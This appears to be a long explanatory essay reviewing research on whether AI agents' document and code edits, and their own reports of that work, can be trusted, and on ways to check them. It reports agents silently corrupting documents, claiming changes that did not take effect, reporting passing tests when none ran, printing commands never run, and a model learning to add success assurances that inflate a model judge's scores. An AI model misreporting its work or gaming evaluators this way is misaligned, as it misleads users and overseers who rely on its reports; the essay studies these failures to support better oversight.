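The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Damage should be far smaller after only an edit or two, since the best three had lost about 5% after two edits. But a short test doesn't always predict the results of a long one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and almost 16 points apart after 20.

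The damage averaged 25%, but about 80% of it came from severe failures rather than gradual wear. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as severe if a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no severe failures in 61.9% of its runs. Judging by its figures, severe failures lowered the affected documents' scores by roughly 43 points each, while smaller errors lowered scores by less than 3 points on average. An owner who spot-checks a few edits could therefore find no errors in them and still miss the one that badly damaged the document.

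Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the best models mostly did so by altering it. A missing section is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a ledger that still has all its entries.

Python was the safest field by far. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on documents written in ordinary language, such as fiction and recipes, and on specialised ones such as earnings statements. They also did worse at splitting, merging or classifying content than at making local changes. An agent that handles the shop's pricing code well may therefore be less reliable with its returns page.

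Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing the unnecessary files from the main experiment raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### Do the results apply to current agents?

In the main experiment, the models had to write out whole files as text. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code, the scores after 20 edits fell by an average of six points. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The scores fell even though a coding agent can change one sentence and leave the rest of the file alone, which should prevent accidental damage elsewhere.

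In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison was suspicious of this result, arguing that reading a whole file and writing it back is the same risky process with an extra step. His criticism is fair, though the models could also have used code to make precise changes. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits with code alone and 49% by writing files directly. The experiment therefore shows that basic tools don't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that agents with good editing tools would do this much damage.

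In a later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026), the researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. They say that production systems can reduce the damage by checking their work.

Some of the damage may also come from reversing the edits, and an owner would rarely ask an agent to split a ledger and then merge it again. Laban and colleagues concede that a low score can't show which of the two edits went wrong. A high score doesn't prove that the first edit was good either, because a poor edit may be easy to undo.

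Newer models have replaced all of the top three, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the replacements. The replacements probably do better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart.

Laban and colleagues say that the errors corrupt documents "silently", but they didn't score the models' descriptions of their edits. A model that reported losing three ledger entries would have received the same score as one that didn't mention the loss. DELEGATE-52 therefore shows that a message like "I reorganised the ledger" may accompany a damaged document, but it doesn't measure how often such messages are false.

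### When polishing changes the meaning

The agent that edited the returns page had a simpler job than reorganising a ledger. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) report that current models still make mistakes in this kind of work. They asked GPT-6-Luna to polish the presentation of 128 scientific papers. They told it to keep every number, citation and factual statement, and to leave every hedge, such as "may" or "likely", exactly as written.

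The model changed 4,616 paragraphs. A program compared the numbers, equations, citations and headings in the two versions, and 92.9% of the changed paragraphs passed. GPT-6.1-Sol then judged whether each paragraph still made the same claims with the same strength, and 74.8% passed both checks. About 18% of the changed paragraphs therefore kept their numbers and citations but failed the check on meaning. The returns page would also pass the first check and fail the second, because the edit kept "14 days" but removed "usually".

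The model that checked meaning also made mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample and objected to 30 of 1,002 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had approved, and one of the researchers judged 13 of the 30 invalid. Nobody checked the rejected paragraphs by hand, so some may have been harmless. In an earlier trial, none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed. This is not very surprising, because a single failed paragraph could fail a whole rewrite, and the later failure rate works out at about nine paragraphs per paper.

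Older models changed even more when the request encouraged it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes asking two models to make cautious scientific paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". In all 45 cases, the edits overstated the evidence by removing hedges or adding unsupported claims. Explicit rules against this reduced the rate to 60–63%. The word "compelling" may have encouraged stronger claims, but people do make requests like this.

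A model asked to fix only the grammar can still change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. After Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the essay said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason and contradicted the conclusion.

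Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did when revising their own work, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. But the models also received an expert's feedback, which could cover claims and evidence as well as wording, and this may have conflicted with the instruction to fix only grammar. The researchers measured meaning partly with a program that places similar texts close together, and changes in style can also affect where such programs place a text. The reversed sentence is clearer evidence than the average shift.

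### Changes that don't survive, and changes nobody requested

An agent can also report an edit correctly and still leave the user with an unchanged document. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 280 formatting tasks in real Word documents. A Word file is a compressed folder of XML, a text format that labels each part of a document. Some agents unpacked the folder, edited the XML and packed it up again. This could break references between the parts, and Word might then refuse to open the file or silently discard the edit.

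In that case, an agent that checks its work by rereading the XML will find the change and can truthfully report making it, but the owner will open the file in Word and see the old formatting. Ding and colleagues describe this as one cause of failure but don't say how often it happened.

They also checked whether the agents had altered anything else. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left every other object they compared unchanged in 90.6% of 840 attempts, while Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 62.7%. Some of the remaining attempts may have produced missing or unreadable files rather than unwanted edits. Some unwanted edits changed the text itself, although the tasks asked only for formatting.

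Looking at the page isn't a reliable way to find such changes. The researchers showed GPT-5.5 screenshots from before and after each intended edit, with a list of 81 properties that might differ. It found only about 35% of the changes, often missing differences in font or spacing. Some damage doesn't appear on the page. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents' plausible edits sometimes broke formulas, bookmarks and the rules that limit what people can enter in a cell. If an agent replaces a formula in the shop's accounts with its current result, the total will look right but won't update when somebody changes a price.

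### Summaries of document edits

Very little direct evidence exists on whether models describe their document edits accurately. Laban, Abdulhai, Ding, and Yang and Wang measured the edited documents but not the models' descriptions of the edits. OverclaimBench's review tasks tested agents' reports of what they had read, not of what they had changed. The closest evidence comes from code, where Gong and colleagues found pull request descriptions that left out significant changes.

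In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could ask a model to polish a page and list every change of meaning, then have people compare the list with the two versions. The researchers would need to count both omitted changes and false entries. The agent's claim that "the policy is unchanged" would be a false entry, and the message "I tightened the wording" alone would omit two changes.

### What a comparison reveals and misses

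The owner doesn't have to wait for this research, because a computer can compare the two versions without the agent's help. A line-by-line comparison, or diff, marks each line that an edit removed or added:

    - Refunds usually arrive within 14 days.
    + Refunds arrive within 14 days.

This is enough to refute the claim that the policy hasn't changed, as long as the owner sees why "usually" mattered. A diff shows where the text differs but not which differences are important. In Yang and Wang's experiment, a diff would have marked about 36 paragraphs per paper without showing which nine had failed the checks.

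How useful a diff is also depends on the type of document:

- **Prose.** Many programs store a whole paragraph as one line, so a single changed word marks the entire paragraph. Comparing word by word fixes this, but if the agent has rewritten every sentence, nearly everything is still marked.
- **Tables.** If an agent sorts a price list and also changes one price, a diff may mark most of the rows as moved and bury the new price among them. Matching rows by product number would leave only the price.
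- **Structured files.** A program can compare objects instead of lines. *ACE* (2026) describes a slide editor that gives every object a permanent identifier, so it can list exactly what an agent added, removed or modified. Such a program can still miss any property it doesn't read.

Asking another model whether two versions of a document mean the same thing is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, its ratings had a correlation of only .47 with their own scores when the two versions were of similar length. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

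Comparing versions of a document can't reveal a change that the agent should have made but didn't. If the owner extends the refund period to 30 days and the agent updates only the returns page, the diff will look correct even though the help page still lists 14 days.

Software can also restrict how the agent edits. In *FilingLoop* (2026), agents revise corporate disclosure documents by submitting the text to replace and its replacement. The text to replace must occur exactly once, and the agent identifies the reviewer's comment that each edit answers. The software records any edit it couldn't apply, so an agent's written reply to a comment can be compared with what happened to the text. These restrictions would prevent accidental changes elsewhere on the returns page, but the agent could still leave "usually" out of a replacement sentence.

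## Whether readers can spot a false explanation

Comparing two versions of a page helps only if the reader notices which changes matter. We can't tell how often readers notice them from the acceptance rates for mismatched pull requests. Experiments in which the researchers already know which statements or answers are wrong provide better evidence.

### Judging statements about code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer judged ten *assertions*, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. A language model had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. Each assertion came with a short function and a description of what the function should do. The programmers had to assume that the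 function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

One function takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. This is the wrong assertion for it, with clearer names than the original:

    assert result == sorted([v for v in a
                             if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])

The part in square brackets goes through list `a` and keeps every value that is also in `b`. If `a` contains 1, 1 and 2, and `b` contains 1 and 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two because it keeps both copies from `a`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised it as right.

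Across all 26 functions, programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. If 80 of every 100 assertions were correct, programmers would accept about 59 correct ones and 10 wrong ones at these rates. An assertion they accepted would then have about an 85% chance of being correct, only slightly higher than the original 80%.

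Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in English. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some added a requirement, some left one out, and some did both. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit, even from exact ones.

Comments that left out a requirement seemed to make programmers' judgments less accurate. Programmers who saw them were correct roughly 54% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw exact comments (an odds ratio of 0.58) and 63% for those who saw no comment. The incomplete comments also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

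The evidence for this harm is modest. The researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, and they report a significant drop only for incomplete comments, not for plainly incorrect ones. If the difference is real, it may be partly because an incomplete comment contains nothing false for a reader to notice.

To learn how people reached their judgments, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 judgments, they read the English text first and then looked for the same thing in the code. They often compared the two clause by clause, which works well if a requirement is missing but is less likely to expose the mistake in the assertion above, which appears only when a list contains repeats.

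Trying an example would expose that mistake, but developers mostly did this when they were already suspicious. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 the example confirmed an earlier impression. They were mistaken in 7 of the 12 judgments that relied at least partly on intuition, compared with 4 of the other 38 judgments. The shop owner could likewise settle the question by trying an order of exactly 100, but would first have to think of doing so.

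### What people say and what they do

*Trust* usually means what people report about a system, while *reliance* means whether they act on its advice. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They asked 34 people with programming experience, including 16 developers and eight students, to each accept or reject nine small code changes, with a recommendation from GPT-4o on each change. Three changes came with the recommendation alone, three also had review comments, and three had the recommendation with comments and detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

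| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 times (67%) |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 times (89%) |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 times (77%) |

Participants said they trusted the system most when it gave detailed explanations, but they rejected its advice more often with those explanations than with the comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gave people more to question. Every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed explanations, and one noticed that it seemed to contradict the recommendation.

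The drop from 89% to 77% could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A programming error also made some code changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than another. There is firmer evidence that detailed explanations raised trust and comments raised reliance, compared with a bare recommendation.

The experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision. Someone who accepted every recommendation without checking it would have scored 100%. By that measure, the extra scrutiny produced only mistakes, though it might have been useful if some of the advice had been wrong.

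Participants probably didn't read everything. The comments and detailed explanations averaged nearly 800 words per change, which would take over three minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Participants spent an average of 166 seconds on each of these changes, including time reading the code, and 164 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

### Accurate explanations of flawed work

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales, including flawed ones. Participants saw no code, only a plain-language explanation that the researchers had checked and corrected to match what the code did. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

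Participants still caught none of the flaws consistently, though many required no technical knowledge to spot. The AI's explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of these marketers didn't object. In another task, the AI looked for the best way to raise sales but left out any option that involved spending more on advertising than the company had before, and nobody pointed this out.

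In a second survey, 18 other professionals saw the analyses broken into separate steps. In one analysis, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, a fairly obvious flaw. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When alternative methods were also listed for each step, four of nine noticed. These groups are too small to show that the layout caused the difference.

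This result matters for coding agents because readers may not compare even an accurate explanation with what they wanted. An agent could truthfully tell the shop owner, "The discount applies when the total is at least 100", and the owner might approve that rule despite having wanted a different one.

### Reading the record of an agent's actions

A reader who distrusts the explanation can look at what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. The interface shows screenshots alongside text describing the agent's steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

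In the first study, one person asked for side dishes to go with a pizza. The written record listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

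The second study tested different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. Each design came with different tasks, so some of this gap may be due to differences in task difficulty.

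Professional analysts can follow a similar pattern. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked AI-written analyses by first asking what the AI had done. They asked whether the result made sense only after something looked wrong. An analysis with a sensible procedure but one bad step could therefore pass their check.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements with links to the evidence for each one. People found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but gave the right verdict only slightly more often, 37 times out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. They were more confident in those mistakes with the new design, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

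Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, got a better result with VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions. They got 76% right with the ordinary log and 95% with the diagram, which also took them less than half as long. But the questions asked what the agent had done and where it had gone wrong, so participants could find the answers in the record. Deciding whether a finished job meets a request is harder, because the record may not contain the information needed to judge it.

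### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to help because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer.

The main example is a maze. If an AI only says that there is a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding the route. The drawing would help much less if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because the person would also need the shortest routes to the other two.

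Unlike the drawn route, most explanations don't help the reader check the answer. An AI might call a film review positive and highlight the phrases that influenced it. Even if those phrases were the cause, the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. "I followed the existing convention" could be faithful and still not help the owner decide whether the discount is right. "An order of exactly 100 gets the discount" would help at once, whatever caused the agent to write `>=`.

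Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted the studies.

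The newer experiments are consistent with the idea that an explanation helps when it makes a claim easy to check, although none of them set out to test it. Kaufman and colleagues' exact comments didn't help. They restated an assertion in English without showing whether it was true of the function. An example with a repeated value would have made that easy to check. Virk and Liu's clearest improvement also fits, since separate steps made it simple to compare one tested price with the range in the request.

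Two results suggest that making an answer easier to check isn't always enough. Virk and Liu's marketers could easily have asked about holidays, but most didn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made evidence quicker to find, yet accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that their interface repeated the agent's own claims, which helped readers check the answer against those claims but not necessarily against the facts. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement with a green tick.

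*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five earlier experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when checking it took less effort or more depended on the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites work in which making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's reduced overreliance but took more effort. The shop owner could do this by writing down what should happen at 99, 100 and 101 before opening the agent's report.

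Fok and Weld also question the usual way of judging reliance, which counts it as appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. By that standard, a sound decision can be judged inappropriate because of bad luck. They prefer to ask whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. An owner who can't program might reasonably rely on an agent that fixes 82% of bugs, but still needs a way to limit the damage when accepted fixes fail.

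### From experiments to daily work

None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary work. Participants judged short, unfamiliar examples, usually within an hour, and lost nothing by accepting a mistake. At work, people know their own projects, can run the code and face the consequences of missing a mistake, so they might catch more. But participants were also told to look for mistakes and saw far more of them than they would at work. Someone who has just read 20 accurate reports may read the next one less carefully.

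Using students may matter less than it seems, because Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience or familiarity with language models predicted accuracy. But Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, reviewed 89 studies of AI coding tools and concluded that novices were particularly prone to over-reliance. They also found few long-term studies, so it is unclear whether readers become more careful after an agent misleads them or less careful as they get used to it.

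The amount of code is a clearer difference. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines a week to 10,000 to 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study spent about two minutes on each question. At two minutes for every ten lines, reviewing 10,000 lines would take about 33 hours. In a survey of about 200 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

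*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four shortcuts developers take when checking an agent's work, including treating the agent's plan as a guide to what it did, reading test results instead of code, and spot-checking summaries and stated reasons. These save time, but agents often depart from their plans, and the tests they write can contain the same mistakes as their code.

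Some developers also ask the agent to check its own work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. The two groups that most often asked Copilot to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves.

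One of those groups was a single developer, who asked the agent for a check in 29.5% of prompts. The developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, among the better results, but they scored zero for explaining it and said, "I didn't really look at any files." The other group's four members spent more time than anyone else reviewing Copilot's output, so they were still checking its work. Because the study had only ten participants, Qiao and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds more widely, or that asking the agent for checks causes people to check less themselves.

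## Ways to check an explanation without relying on its author

A developer who asks an agent to check its own work is still relying on the author. They could instead compare the agent's report with records, show it to a second model, turn it into a test a computer can run, or ask for a mathematical proof. Each of these methods gives a stronger guarantee than the one before it but covers fewer kinds of claim. Records can help check almost anything the agent says it did, while a proof only covers a claim that someone has stated exactly.

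### Comparing the report with records

Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent, collected public complaints about agents that reported work they hadn't done. The complaints don't measure how common the problem is, and the company has a product to sell, but its advice is easy to follow. For each claim, the owner looks directly at the place where the work would have left a trace. Explyt estimates that each check takes less than a minute.

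| Claim | Where to look | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I saved the fix to the project's history" | The latest entry in the history and the list of unsaved changes | The entry may be on the wrong branch |
| "I updated the help page" | The changed lines in that file | The change may be smaller than the agent described |
| "All tests pass" | The number of tests, their results and the time of the run | The run may have come before the last edit |
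| "The new version is live" | The version number of the running service | The service may be healthy but out of date |

Software can do some of this matching. When a claim named a file or a command, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's program looked for the first log entry containing that name. For a claim such as "I did not modify the config", the program counted the claim as supported if no entry involved that file.

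A log entry that matches the agent's report shows that the agent did something with the file, but not that it did what it reported. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up note, in seven places in an application. For one of them, a button on a chart, it had added the supporting code but never attached the tooltip to the button. The log would have shown an edit to the right file, so finding the error would have required checking the changed lines.

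Even a complete and genuine log can mislead. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot could run a project's tests through a program called CTest and adjust the code until they passed. In April, a user reported a fault to vscode-cmake-tools, the project that maintains this feature, in an issue that Explyt quotes. Copilot had asked CTest to run a test whose name matched nothing. CTest ran no tests and returned exit code 0, which programs use to signal success, and Copilot told the user that all the tests had passed. The maintainers found that CTest returned 0 both when tests passed and when none matched, so the agent couldn't tell the difference, and they fixed the tool.

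Linking the claim to the log would not have caught this error, because the log held a real test command and a real success signal. The owner would have had to check the number of tests. Build tools can cause a similar mistake when they report success from a stored result without building anything new.

Output that an agent pastes into its message isn't a record of what it ran, because the model wrote that text. In one complaint, an agent printed commands to save and upload its work, but only as ordinary text, and never ran them. The user could tell because the session log contained no results for those commands.

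Records can't prove or disprove claims about reasons, such as "I followed the existing convention". Even when the log contains the evidence, as it does for the `>=`, someone still has to notice that `>=` conflicts with "more than 100".

### Giving a second model the report and the log

Many claims don't mention anything specific that a program could search for. For example, "I cleaned up the checkout code" might refer to a dozen edits or to none. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, rule-based checks were enough to settle only 45.2% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others.

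Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and everything that came before it in the session, picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of false claim they had already found, such as a real test result credited to the wrong version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

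| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that really were unsupported | 91% | 79% |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

About one claim in five was unsupported. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, about one in 30 was unsupported, compared with one in ten among those the plain request didn't flag. An owner who used FaithDetector could therefore spend most of their time on the flagged claims. At least one of its false alarms was understandable, because an installation command had almost certainly created a file but nothing in the log confirmed it.

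Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge did much worse. The two researchers sampled 99 claims it had judged, hid its verdicts, and decided by hand whether any action in the log supported each claim.

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepted** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person rejected** | 37 | 26 |

The model caught only 26 (41%) of the 63 claims that the person rejected. Its approval was very weak evidence that a claim was supported, since 56% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, compared with 64% of all the claims.

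The difficulty of the claims probably explains much of the gap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules had already dealt with many of the claims that named a file or command, so the model judged the remaining claims, many of which were borderline. When the researchers first coded these claims with a middle option for partial support, they chose it in 77% of their judgments. Two careful people might well disagree about such claims if they could only answer yes or no. Yang and colleagues left out claims that the records couldn't settle, and about four-fifths of the claims they kept were supported.

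The judges also worked under different conditions. FaithDetector had the whole earlier session and detailed instructions, while the other model had the claim and a list of actions that might match it. Instructions can matter a lot. When FaithDetector's model was given the same records with a plain request, it missed three times as many unsupported claims as it did with the detailed instructions. The judges may also have differed in ability, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't name the model they used.

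The 87% may also be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that estimating what the detector misses would require reading beyond the claims already extracted from the reports. Nobody has run both judges on the same claims, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

The failed validation is still useful because the errors mostly went one way, with the model wrongly accepting 37 claims and wrongly rejecting seven. Reassuring language can also sway model judges. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found their judge's leniency only because they checked 99 verdicts by hand. Anyone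 who plans to rely on a model judge could also check its verdicts by hand on a sample of their own agent's claims.

### Comparing a description with the changed lines

A maintainer reviewing a pull request may have no log, only the description and the changed lines. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot a false description from these alone. The researchers collected accurate commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to saved changes, from 50 open-source projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify copies in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, mentioning a change that nobody had made, or giving the wrong purpose. After filtering, the test had 19,967 falsified messages and 32,160 accurate ones. The researchers inspected 700 of the falsified messages by hand and found that 694 were false.

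On average, six open-weight models caught 63.8% of the false messages and accepted 86.0% of the accurate ones. The paper's summary swaps these figures, but its results for each kind of error match the overall results only if 63.8% is the share of false messages caught. That share ranged from 22% for Llama 3.1 8B to 85% for Kimi K2, which also rejected 17% of the accurate messages.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where clearly false descriptions are uncommon. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 descriptions are false, close to the rate Gong and colleagues found in pull requests. Kimi K2 would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag about 170 of the other 980, so only one flag in 11 would be right. Maintainers would soon stop reading the flags. Newer models may do better, but this test was probably easier than real review, because the researchers kept a false message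 only if Claude could tell that it didn't match the change. That filter would have removed some of the subtler errors.

Models had the most trouble with messages that gave a false purpose, catching 47% of them on average, compared with 69% of messages that named the wrong component. In one example from Apache Doris, a database program, a developer fixed a bug by removing a debugging line that could make a function return zero instead of the true number of bytes. The falsified message said the change was for "improved monitoring". The most accurate of the six models, gpt-oss-20B, accepted this message with every version of the prompt, including one that supplied 20 lines of surrounding code.

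The model could hardly have found the reason, because the changed lines didn't contain it. A second model would have the same trouble checking the claim "I followed the existing convention" if it saw only the changed lines.

### Looking for contradictions in the author's answers

Even when no record can settle a claim, its author may contradict itself. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* presents a method called MetaReJ that looks for such contradictions. It questions the model that wrote an explanation, but doesn't simply ask whether the explanation is right. The method relies on two expectations about a model that has understood a bug:

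- If someone rewrites the program but leaves the bug in place, the model's explanation of the rewritten version should also apply to the original.
- If someone changes the program so that it has a different bug, the model's explanation of that bug should not apply to the original.

MetaReJ tests these expectations in four steps:

1. It creates five versions of the faulty program with the same bug and five with a different one. It runs the existing tests to confirm that each version fails in the expected way.
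2. It gives the model each new version along with the model's original fix, and asks for an explanation of how to repair that version.
3. It asks the model whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The model can answer yes, no or not sure.
4. It counts the answers that break the expectations:

        score = (wrong answers + 0.5 × "not sure" answers) / 10

If the score is above 0.5, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

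In one example, a Java function could return an empty reference because it didn't check whether a piece of text existed. The repair system ThinkRepair attributed the bug to the wrong behaviour, but its fix still passed every available test. MetaReJ rewrote the function with its conditions nested differently, which left the bug in place, and ThinkRepair's model marked its explanation of this version as not applying to the original function. MetaReJ then introduced a different bug by changing `>= 0` to `> 0`, and the model marked its explanation of that bug as applying to the original function. Both answers were wrong, so MetaReJ flagged ThinkRepair's original explanation.

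The researchers tested MetaReJ on 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Human labelers had found 69.3% of them wrong. In a variation, Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions in step 3 in place of the model that had written the explanation.

| Repair system and its model | Wrong explanations caught by MetaReJ | Correct ones wrongly flagged | Wrong ones caught with Claude answering | Correct ones wrongly flagged |
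|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair (CodeLlama 13B) | 72% | 23% | 75% | 40% |
| ReInFix (GPT-4o) | 50% | 9% | 48% | 20% |
| MORepair (CodeLlama 13B) | 70% | 28% | 79% | 40% |

Using a more capable outside model made the results worse overall, mainly because MetaReJ rejected more correct explanations. MetaReJ checks for contradictions, and a disagreement between Claude and the original model doesn't mean that either model contradicted itself. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against the principle that the author of an explanation shouldn't be the one to check it.

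The result therefore doesn't show that models judge their own work well. The study also asked each model directly whether its own explanation was untrue. ThinkRepair's model labelled 98% of its wrong explanations untrue, but also practically all of its correct ones. ReInFix's model identified only 19% of its wrong explanations. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite research showing that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own writing. An author's answers are more useful when the questioner already knows how they should relate to one another.

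MetaReJ most often failed because a model kept giving the same wrong explanation however the program changed. An agent that had consistently misread the shop's request would do the same. Its explanations would all state that the discount should apply from 100 upwards, whatever the version of the code, so they would never contradict each other. The models in the study were also old, and a better model might contradict itself less often even when it is wrong. The method also used a lot of tokens, roughly 30,000 for each explanation.

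### Turning an explanation into something that runs

Another way to check an explanation is to act on it. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes an early version of this idea, a benchmark called HumanEvalExplain. A model explains a correct function, then writes the function again from that explanation alone. If the new code works, the explanation counts as good.

The shop owner could try this with "Orders over 100 now get the discount". A fresh session that saw only this sentence would probably write `total > 100`. The new code and the agent's code would give different results for an order of exactly 100, so the explanation doesn't match the agent's code. The method can mislead, though. The new code may fail because the explanation was too short to rebuild anything from, or it may work because the model guessed what the explanation left out.

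Kang and colleagues' tool, AutoCodeSherpa, skips the rebuilding and writes the explanation as code. For each bug, it tries to produce three conditions:

- The **input condition** states which inputs trigger the bug.
- The **infection condition** states what is wrong inside the program at a particular line.
- The **output condition** states what goes wrong in the result.

One of their examples comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. SymPy could not evaluate one user-defined function applied to another. If `f` squares a number and `g` doubles it, then `f(g(2))` should come to 16, but SymPy returned the expression `f(g(2))` unchanged. AutoCodeSherpa explained the bug in four steps:

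1. **It generalised from the bug report.** A model listed more inputs that should trigger the bug, with the expected result for each. For example, `g(f(2))` should come to 8.
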